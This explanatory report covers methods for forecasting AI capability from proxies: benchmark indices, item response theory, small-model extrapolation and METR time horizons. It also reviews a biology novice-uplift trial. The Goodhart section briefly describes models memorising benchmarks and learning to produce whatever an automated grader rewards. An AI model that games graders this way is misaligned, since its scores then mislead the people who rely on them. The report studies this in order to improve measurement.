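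The average errors also need comparing with the spread of the models' scores. Song and colleagues tried lasso regression, a standard method that selects questions and fits the forecast in one step. When fitted to all 14 models, it reproduced their SWE-bench Verified scores perfectly. For models left out of the fit, the correlation between forecasts and actual scores fell to 0.16. The average error was still 2.8 points, compared with 2.1 for PACE, presumably because the models' scores were close together. Guessing the average score for every model might have done about as well as the lasso.

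The lasso failed because there were too many questions for so few models. The 19 benchmarks contain almost 60,000 questions. With 13 models, an unrelated score has a little under a 1% chance of correlating with the target at 0.7 or more in either direction, so hundreds of questions could look useful by chance. PACE reduces this problem by scoring each question separately before fitting anything, but doesn't remove it. For SWE-bench Verified, which involves only text and code, 63 of the 100 selected questions are visual puzzles or questions about web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate leading models best, while most of the models already handle the ordinary coding questions. That may be right for these 14 models, but it gives little reason to expect the same questions to work for a model with unusually good or bad vision.

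Noise in the target scores also matters, because each agent benchmark has only 102 to 500 tasks. Song and colleagues therefore fit the regression to many resampled versions of the target scores instead of treating each score as exact. This lowered the average error from 4.6 to 3.8 points and raised the average rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.81.

Leaving out one model is an easy test here because many of the models have a close relative in the set, which includes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and two versions each of Kimi K2 and MiniMax M2. The paper says that errors may grow for models with a different architecture or training method, and recommends updating the calibration set periodically. The models in the set date from 2025 and early 2026, so it already lacks current frontier models.

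### Sixteen questions for 112 tasks

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, use far more calibration data. Their dataset, WILD, contains the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They apply item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In a common version with a single ability per model, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

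1/(1 + exp[−α(θ − δ)]),

where θ is the model's ability, δ the question's difficulty and α how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Their version gives each model one general ability and three more specific ones.

They estimate the difficulties from 55 models, then choose questions for a new model one at a time. In the simplest version, the most informative question is one the new model has about an even chance of answering correctly, because an almost certain result adds little information. They instead look for the question that most reduces uncertainty about the tasks they want to predict.

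After the new model had answered 16 questions, the average error in predicting its scores on 112 tasks that none of those questions came from was below 7 percentage points. After 128 questions it was below 6, so eight times as many questions reduced the error by only about one point. Part of the remaining error is chance, since each score being predicted is an average over just 128 questions. The rest presumably reflects how much performance can differ between tasks. Taking the length of questions and answers into account when choosing questions reduced the text needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 22,000.

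An error of 7 points is small enough to show roughly where a new model stands, but too large to tell two leading models apart. The test was also easier than forecasting the next generation, because Krumdick and colleagues chose the ten test models at random from the same 65. Their main analysis excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are the models forecasters now care about most. A preliminary check suggested that the results apply to reasoning models too.

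### From a small model to a large one

Before training a large model, a developer can train small ones on the same data and extrapolate from their results. Extrapolating is difficult for reasoning tasks because small models often fail almost all of them. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with 1 billion parameters appeared to get worse at competition mathematics during training, while larger ones improved steadily.

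Their method, rBridge, tests how well a small model predicts a leading model's reasoning, rather than whether it can solve the problems itself. The leading model first writes out its reasoning for each problem. The small model then assigns a probability to each word of this text, given the words before it. The score is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, with more weight on words to which the leading model gave a high probability. A small model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probabilities to the right steps.

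One study compared a 1-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter model at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens of the same data. It then fitted a curve from the small model's score to the large model's accuracy on six benchmarks, leaving out a fifth of the points at a time.

| Proxy from the 1-billion-parameter model | Average R² on the points used for fitting | Average error on the points left out |
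|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the benchmark itself | 0.30 | 3.7 points |
| Surprise at the leading model's reasoning, unweighted | 0.87 | 1.5 points |
| rBridge | 0.87 | 1.4 points |

Nearly all the improvement came from using the leading model's reasoning, and the weights added little. For a target model with 32 billion parameters, rBridge's average error was 1.5 points.

However, both models improve as they see more data, so almost any score that rises smoothly during training would follow the large model's accuracy fairly well. Using the curve on a different training set is a harder test. Koh and colleagues did this once, predicting a 7-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter one.

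| Benchmark | Accuracy with the old data | Forecast for the new data | Actual accuracy with the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.5% | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 56.9% | 52.3% | 51.5% |
| MMLU Pro (science and engineering) | 10.2% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4% | 54.3% | 44.6% |

The average error was 2.5 points, compared with 5 points for assuming that the new data made no difference. Every forecast got the direction of the change right. But the largest change, which a developer would most want to know about, was a 16-point drop on CommonsenseQA, and the method predicted a drop of only 6 points.

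### Reading expert solutions

Patel and colleagues extend this idea to models from different families. They also run a model on worked solutions, but they calculate 80 statistics instead of one. Each combines one of ten measures, such as whether the expert's next word is among the model's top five predictions, with one of eight ways of weighting the words, such as by rarity. The expert only has to supply text, so the solutions can come from people or from commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. In a shorter account, *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, Patel (2026) argues that a handful of expert solutions will always be easier to get than the full test environment.

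In their first test, they ranked 18 reasoning models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks. They fitted a weighted sum of the 80 statistics to results on four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two. The average rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the models' loss on ordinary web text and 0.33 for rBridge. rBridge's high R² came from checkpoints that shared the same training data, and the relation doesn't seem to carry over to models trained in different ways.

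The rank correlation of 0.81 is mainly evidence about new tasks rather than new models. The researchers fitted the weights on a random 60% of the models but calculated the correlation over all 18, so most of the ranked models had already contributed scores on other benchmarks to the fit. A rank correlation also doesn't give a new model's score.

The second test was to predict which of 25 training datasets would give the best model with 1 billion parameters. The best single statistic, computed from models with as few as 4 million parameters, ranked more than 85% of the pairs of datasets correctly. Reaching that accuracy by running the benchmarks on small models took about 10,000 times as much compute. At 85% accuracy, about 45 of the 300 pairs are still in the wrong order, so the method is better for discarding poor datasets than for choosing between the best two.

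The HellaSwag forecast comes from the third test, which covered ten benchmarks. The expert-solution statistics had an average error of 2.4 points at the end of training, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for a curve based on compute alone, but they gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, their error was 6.9 points and the compute curve's was almost zero. Their average was lower because none of their errors was as large as the 13 points that loss produced on one benchmark. All of these results come from one training run of one model, and Patel and colleagues haven't tested the method on agent tasks.

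### Correcting small runs with past training curves

A developer that has made many similar training runs can use them to correct the result of a small one. Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, did this at Meta to predict how much a proposed change, such as a new layer or input, would improve the full-size model. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that forecasts the rest of a curve from its early part. The models they studied recommend content or advertisements and are not language models.

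The forecast starts from the average of past training curves. If a new run is above that average early on, past runs show how much of such a difference usually remains at the end. With a single early reading y₀, the forecast of the final value is

m₁ + (c/v)(y₀ − m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the average early and final values in past runs, c is the covariance between early and final values, and v is the variance of the early ones. This is an ordinary regression forecast, and the Gaussian process extends it to many readings at once. It also gives an uncertainty for each forecast, so developers can reject the uncertain ones and pay for a full run.

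Wesanekar and colleagues express errors as multiples of the noise floor, which is the variation between repeated runs of an unchanged model. An error below 1 is smaller than the difference chance alone produces.

| Model and prediction task | Proposed changes tested | Error of the small run | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, clicks | 14 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Larger model, clicks (first task) | 7 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
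| Larger model, clicks (second task) | 7 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Larger model, purchases and similar actions | 7 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The correction helped most where the small run was inaccurate and little where its error was already near the noise floor. For the smaller model, the gain of 0.13 is well within the reported spread of about ±0.7, so it could easily be due to chance. The small runs used 79–88% less compute than full ones.

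The researchers repeated the experiment on public data with four types of model and six ways of shrinking each. They say the Gaussian process reduced the error in all 24 cases, but their reported error did not change in one case and fell by less than half a percent in another. The largest reduction was from 4.57 to 0.89, but a simple linear regression reached 0.92, so the Gaussian process barely improved on it.

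In the case with no change at all, the small runs ranked the proposed changes roughly backwards, with a rank correlation of −0.49. In those runs, the tables that store the model's information about users and items had half as many rows and half the width. Halving only the number of rows gave a rank correlation of 0.94. In that experiment, choosing a good way to shrink the model mattered much more than correcting the result afterwards.

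## Benchmark indices tested against measured time horizons

Most of the tests in the previous section held out models whose results the researchers already had. Forecasters published several predictions of METR's time horizons before METR released its measurements, which is a harder test. The direct measurement is the time horizon, in hours of skilled human work, and the proxy is an index built from benchmark scores.

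### How METR measures a time horizon

At the start of 2026 METR's suite had 228 software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 1, 2 and 4 hours give 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks it had too few valid successes and used an expert's figure instead.
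2. The AI model attempts each task several times with the same instructions, and a program scores the result.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time.

The curve is

log[p/(1 − p)] = a − b × log₂(t),

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, a reflects the model's ability and b is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and b is 0.5. It then has a 73% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 27% chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its 80% horizon is only about 35 minutes.

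Most of the difficulty is in the human times. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them. Four attempts at each of the 31 would take at least 1,000 hours of skilled work. If the tasks took a month each, the same exercise would take about 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's time, so the cost of the measurement grows along with the horizon. METR has about 30 staff and gets free computing credits from the large AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

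### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which applies the item response curve from the previous section to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

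The fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link them. For example, suppose all slopes are 1. Model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark, which puts its capability 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model L scores 88% on the easy benchmark (2 units above its difficulty) and 27% on the hard one (1 unit below). The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one, and B is 2 units ahead of A. Errors in L's two scores can make this estimated gap between A and B wrong.

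The index's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale of the public version by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. It fits all the scores jointly, so a model's value can change when new data arrive for other models. Once the scores exist, fitting the index takes only a few seconds.

### How closely the index follows the horizon

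Ho and colleagues took the models METR had measured, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. Their formula, with the horizon in minutes and C for the model's capability, is

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 46 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's figures as 4 minutes, 40 minutes and 3 hours.

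Single benchmarks usually did worse than the index, which had an R² of 0.85 on a test group of about ten models. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few to test, and the other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had 0.75. Six benchmarks beat the index, but none shared more than 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as the index did, so their advantage may well be luck. One of the six was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which reached 0.97 on only about ten shared models, of which perhaps four were in the test group.

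SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. This is odd for a software benchmark, and is probably partly because R² compares the errors with the spread of the values being predicted. If horizons are spread evenly on a log scale from 30 seconds to 3 hours, an R² of 0.85 means a typical error of nearly a factor of two. Among recent models whose horizons all lie within a fourfold range, the same typical error would give an R² of about −1.7. This year's leading models also span a narrow range, so an R² from the whole history of language models is a poor guide to how well the index will separate them.

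In one case from 2025, a benchmark index ranked two models in the opposite order from their measured time horizons. tdko, a LessWrong user, reported that METR had measured the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39 minutes, compared with 80 for Claude Opus 4 and 90 for o3. Epoch AI gives the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro an ECI of 144.6, while Opus 4's capability in Ho and colleagues' paper converts to about 141 on the same scale. At launch, about 5 ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon, so Gemini's horizon should have been roughly 1.7 times as long as Opus 4's, but METR found it was half as long. Ho and colleagues also noticed that Claude models tended to do better than the index implied on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark with images, while Gemini models did the reverse. They call this weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things. METR's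 horizon covers only software tasks, so an index of general ability will tend to underpredict the horizons of models that are unusually good at code.

### Predictions made before the measurement

In December 2025 Epoch used the ECI to predict time horizons for three new models. Aigazine reported the predictions as 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, with an R² of 0.92 on models that METR had already measured. The predictions were public by 14 December, when *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2025) repeated them. METR had published its result for Opus 4.5 by Christmas, when commenters on *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* were still waiting for its results for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2.

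In February 2026, an independent forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI and used it, with some personal judgment, to predict time horizons of 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. That spring, a statistical consultant who had worked with both METR and Epoch published predictions for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Anthropic computes its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, but publishes it only as a chart, so the consultant read the values off the chart.

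| Model and success rate | Basis of the prediction | Predicted | METR's measurement | Did the prediction come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | ECI | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours | Probably |
| GPT-5.2, 50% | ECI | 3.5 hours | 6.6 hours | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | Extended ECI and judgment | 8.7 hours | 14.5 hours, later 12 | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, 50% | Anthropic's index | 40.3 hours | At least 16 hours | Yes, for a later version |
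| Mythos Preview, 80% | Anthropic's index | 5.5 hours | 3.1 hours | Yes, for a later version |

The figures of 6.6 and 14.5 hours are from Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*. The second figure fell to 12 hours after METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by varying amounts.

The five rows are a small sample, and the last two concern the same model. In the four rows with a definite measurement, the prediction was off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, which is about what one would expect from an R² of 0.85 or 0.92 on the full range. This error is large in practice because horizons have recently doubled about every four months.

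The two December errors were almost equal, with METR's figure 1.85 times the prediction for Opus 4.5 and 1.88 times the prediction for GPT-5.2. If Epoch had waited for the Opus 4.5 result and scaled up its GPT-5.2 prediction by the same factor, it would have predicted 6.5 hours, compared with METR's 6.6. The match is partly luck, because METR changed its task suite in January. But a commenter on *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* had already argued that the Opus 4.5 result was evidence that Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 would also get high 50% horizons, because of how METR's tasks are distributed rather than because of a jump in capability.

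Uncertainty in the index also makes the predicted time horizon less certain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, that interval alone turns the prediction of 4.9 hours into a range from 3.5 to 9 hours. The previous section's prediction intervals would widen this range further, because they account for the scatter of models around the line. Epoch's point predictions circulated without either source of uncertainty.

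### Chosen benchmarks and a moving scale

When a model is new, most of its scores come from its developer, who decides which ones to publish. Suppose a capability estimate from a single benchmark is typically off by about 0.2 units in either direction, and a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes the four most flattering results. The average of those four will be about 0.18 units too high, which nearly doubles the predicted horizon under Ho and colleagues' formula. The average of four benchmarks picked at random would typically be off by 0.1 units, with no bias.

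If developers had always been equally selective about which results they reported, the regression would correct for the bias, because the older models' estimated capabilities would be inflated too. But older models have since been tested independently. Although Epoch runs its own evaluations and uses independent leaderboards to limit this bias, these take time, and a forecast is most useful in the first days after a release.

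The February forecast had this problem. GPT-5.3 Codex had three usable scores and Opus 4.6 had four, but they shared only one benchmark, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. Opus's fitted index was nevertheless far higher, largely because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles that had the highest fitted difficulty of any benchmark. The forecaster suspected that both developers had reported benchmarks selectively, and so moved the two predictions closer together. That adjustment may have made the Opus 4.6 prediction less accurate, since METR's figure was well above 8.7 hours.

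Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. Refitting the index lowered its difficulty estimate for ARC-AGI-2 and raised it for SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had changed or had any new scores, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead at 11 hours.

Ho and colleagues had described the cause. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so the fit has data only from the flat bottom of the curve and tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. It then also overestimates the capability of the first model with a high score, until other models score high too. If ARC-AGI-2 supplied a quarter of the evidence about a model and the benchmark's estimated difficulty dropped by 0.3 units, the model's estimated capability would fall by 0.075 units and its predicted horizon by about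 24%.

Anthropic also changed its index, using 11 evaluations instead of 25 for Claude Opus 4.8, and the values for earlier models changed slightly. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the same consultant repeated the regression, and the estimates for Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 to 33.8 hours at 50% success and from 5.5 to 4.6 hours at 80%. The new estimates are closer to METR's, but they came after METR's result, so they aren't predictions. Changing the evaluations lowered the forecast by about a sixth, even though the earlier regression had an R² above 0.99. R² doesn't measure how sensitive a forecast is to the choice of evaluations.

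Anthropic's first chart also mistakenly set the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, whereas Epoch uses the June 2024 model of the same name. This didn't affect the consultant's regression, which was fitted on the chart's own values. But Ho and colleagues put the two models 0.16 units apart, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in the time horizon, so anyone who had put Anthropic's values into Epoch's formula could have got badly wrong estimates.

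### Two versions of Mythos Preview

The clearest apparent miss in the record is Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, which was predicted to be 5.5 hours and measured at 3 hours 6 minutes. The consultant argues that this may not be a miss, because METR tested an early version from February or March, while Anthropic's index used the version launched on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cyber tests, so there may be a similar gap in software engineering.

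At 5 index points per doubling of the time horizon, the original prediction is about 4 points too high and the revised one about 3. Epoch estimates recent progress at the frontier at 14 points a year, so to explain the whole error, the difference between the versions would have to equal about two and a half to three and a half months of ordinary progress. The versions were one or two months apart, so the difference could explain part of the error, or all of it if the last stage of training brought unusually large gains. As the consultant says, only a measurement of the launch version would settle the matter.

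This explanation came after the result, and a forecaster who always looks for reasons to excuse a miss will find them. A version mismatch could just as easily have made a wrong forecast look right. A record of predictions needs to include the exact version, date and reasoning setting for both the prediction and the measurement before the result comes in.

### When the direct measurement reaches its ceiling

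METR's method requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. The chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's task suite. The longest task in the suite took 30 hours, and very few took more than 16.

Horizon estimates are already imprecise below 16 hours. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a rough calculation gives a similar width. If a model completes half of 31 long tasks, its true success rate on such tasks is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. With b at 0.5, the horizon is then uncertain by a factor of 2.7 in each direction, even if all the human times are exact. In practice the upper end is less certain because, as Lee explains, once a model completes some of the hardest tasks, the suite has little left to bound its ability from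 above. According to METR's March note, results also become more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models complete more of the suite.

Above METR's ceiling of 16 hours, the index may well carry more information than the direct measurement. The index still separates Opus 4.8 (predicted 20 hours) from Mythos Preview (predicted 33.8 hours), while METR's suite could give little more than "at least 16" for either. But nobody can check the index's predictions in this range, because METR's result is as consistent with 17 or 400 hours as with the predicted 40.3. The regression line was also fitted to models with shorter horizons, so every prediction above the ceiling is an extrapolation. The regression should treat METR's capped values as lower bounds, because treating them as exact flattens the line and makes later predictions too low.

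A model's 80% horizon can partly check an estimate of its 50% horizon, which is longer. The consultant expected the 80% horizon to stay within METR's range, and Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes the same point against the claim that Mythos had broken the chart. Nguyen and Fithian find that a single slope b for all models predicts held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 criteria. With a common slope, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is the same for every model. In the predictions from Anthropic's index, this ratio is about 7.3. Applying it to METR's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the early Mythos Preview would give a 50% horizon of about 23 hours. This figure is an extrapolation from a direct measurement.

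The other remedy is longer tasks. In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Such a suite can measure longer horizons, and it could test the spring predictions if METR runs the launch version of Mythos Preview on it. But if the human times are experts' guesses and tend to be too high, every model's horizon is too long by the same factor, and more runs of the models won't reveal the error.

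People already use indices where time horizons no longer work. In its investigation of Anthropic, also from November 2026, METR used the company's internal index to judge how fast capabilities were advancing. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated the pace at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

### Whether agreement means confirmation

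Epoch reports that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and calls this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons that October. The reasoning behind such comparisons is that the index and the horizon track each other closely even though they come from different tasks and organisations. That would be unlikely if either were mostly an artefact, so both probably measure something real.

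The third step is the weak one because it fails if the two measures share an artefact. This is the problem of correlated errors again, and there are several reasons to suspect it here.

Both measures use tasks that a program can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists features that METR itself says its tasks lack, including interaction with other agents, tight limits on resources and serious penalties for mistakes. Most benchmarks lack these features too. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which could raise both measures more than it raises the value of the models' work. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method is itself a form of item response theory that uses human time as a guide to difficulty, so both measures summarize a model's ability as one number using a similar curve.

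The index and the time horizon could agree closely even if neither tracked real capability well. Suppose that half of the variation they share is real capability and half is an artefact of using scorable tasks. The two measures could have an R² of 0.85 with each other while each had an R² of only 0.46 with real capability. More data on the index and the horizon alone could not distinguish this case from one without the artefact.

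The index and measured horizons also agree partly because models have improved on nearly everything since 2020, and any two scores that rose over that period will correlate strongly. A fairer test would be whether the index predicts horizons better than release date does, or whether it correctly orders models released within a few months of each other. On the second test, the index ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4 in the wrong order.

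Uneven task difficulty does not seem to explain the acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian find that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress could therefore appear to speed up as models pass through the 2-to-30-minute range. But o1 already had a time horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, and most of the growth since then has been above that range, where each doubling should be harder.

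Distinguishing real capability from a measurement artefact requires a third measure that the artefact doesn't affect. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap was expected, because METR times people who are skilled but new to the task, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. That remainder is uncertain, because Naam's 16 minutes includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and researchers' everyday requests are not a random sample of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of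 an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

These results mostly concern the level models have reached, and an index that overestimates that level could still rank models correctly. But Naam claims the gap is growing, which would mean the index also overestimates the trend.

The artefact does not harm forecasts of METR's next measurement, and even helps them, because whatever inflates the benchmark scores also inflates the horizon. But the close fit between the ECI and the horizon is no reason to trust either one more when forecasting how much work a model will do in an office.

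### What a composite would need

Each forecast above uses the index alone and is then simply compared with METR's measurement when it becomes available. None combines the two, though METR's intervals are so wide that the index could still add information after METR has measured a model.

For Opus 4.6, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours and the forecaster estimated 8.7. On a log scale, METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours corresponds to a standard error of roughly one doubling. The December predictions were also off by about one doubling. If the errors were independent and unbiased, the two estimates would get about equal weight, giving a composite of about 10 hours with an interval of 4 to 25. The composite is close to METR's point estimate, and its main benefit is that 66 hours no longer looks plausible.

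Those assumptions are doubtful. Both December predictions were too low, which suggests a bias, but a correction based on two models is little better than a guess. A usable composite would need more predictions, each made in advance for a named version, using an index frozen at that time. It would also need a standard error for the index that covers the choice of benchmarks, since the refits changed estimates by a sixth or more with no change in the model.

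A more ambitious approach would fit the benchmarks and METR's tasks in a single statistical model. This is possible because the ECI and METR's time horizons both use forms of item response theory, and the human times would fix the scale in hours. Each new AI model would start with an estimate from its benchmark scores, and every METR run would make that estimate more precise, including runs on tasks near the ceiling. This approach requires METR's results for each task, which are public, rather than just the final time horizons. It also requires a separate measure of software ability, or the fit would repeat the mistake with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch already computes a software version of the ECI for models with at least two software benchmarks, which would be a natural place to start.

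## Why direct measurements and proxies disagree

METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at almost twice what the benchmark index had predicted. Whether a forecaster should average two such figures or discard one depends on why they differ. The previous section showed that a mismatched model version or selectively reported scores can explain some gaps. Five other causes also matter, and identifying each requires different evidence.

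### Five causes

Sampling noise is the easiest cause to check. In the earlier example of an expert score of 47% and an automated score of 60%, the 13-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors wide if the two samples are independent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred comparisons. Collecting more grades of both kinds would shrink the gap towards zero if it were due only to noise. Otherwise, the gap would settle at some other value. The largest gap among 20 models is weaker evidence of a real disagreement, because chance alone would make about one gap in 20 wider than two standard errors.

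The proxy may also measure something other than the target. Automated tests check whether a code change works, but maintainers also care whether the code is readable. To identify this cause, the evaluator needs items scored both ways and a reason for each disagreement. If the same reasons appear in both old and new models, the gap is probably stable, and a regression fitted on earlier models already corrects for it.

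That correction fails if the relation has changed since calibration, which only direct measurements of a few recent models can reveal.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Selection alone is enough to cause this. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest proxy score. Each score is the version's true quality plus an independent error with the same variance. On average, the winner's proxy score is about 3.5 units above the mean, where a unit is the standard deviation of true quality, but its true quality is only about 1.8 units above, because picking the highest score also favors versions with large positive errors. The proxy is unbiased across all 100 versions, so a random sample of them would not reveal the problem. With 10,000 versions, the proxy would overrate the winner by about 2.7 units.

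In this example the winner is at least better than average. Training a model on the proxy itself can do more damage, because it may raise the model's score in ways that leave quality unchanged or even reduce it.

An evaluator can check for this by scoring the released version on a similar proxy that was not used in training or selection. In the example, the second score would average 1.8 units instead of 3.5. A model that has memorised a benchmark's questions would similarly do worse on new ones. But new questions won't show that a model has learned to produce what a particular automated grader rewards if the same grader marks the answers.

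The direct measurement can also be wrong. Evaluators can check it on items whose correct result they already know, as METR did when it asked maintainers to review changes that their projects had already merged. Evaluators can also have different graders repeat the measurement, or alter its design and see whether the result changes.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, leading language models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and people worried that the models could help beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested directly whether models help beginners in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

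Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that simulate a virology workflow. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each result came from. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

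| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rates assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rates forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome than the group without them, but only nine people across both groups succeeded. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Its success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

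That interval includes the 2.25-fold increase that the forecasters expected from models, from 12% to 27%. The trial therefore didn't refute their forecast of the relative effect, but it did refute their forecast of the success rate, because 27% of 77 people is about 21 and only four succeeded. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the tasks were, but it's unclear whether they were wrong about how much models help. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

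Hong and colleagues recovered some precision by pooling the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Some benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

Noise explains much of the apparent conflict between the trial and the written tests, but the two also measure different things. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the participants given models never uploaded an image to them, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that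 are hard to describe in text.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) helps separate these explanations because its novices worked only at a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four (interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices can therefore get useful written answers from models, which suggests that part of the difficulty in the trial was turning those answers into laboratory work. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different people and tasks.

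If the target is what mid-2025 models did for inexperienced people in a laboratory, the trial was designed to measure this more directly than the proxies, but it was too small to give a precise answer. People now mostly want to know what current models could do, perhaps for more skilled or determined users, and it is only an assumption that the trial is the better guide to that. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

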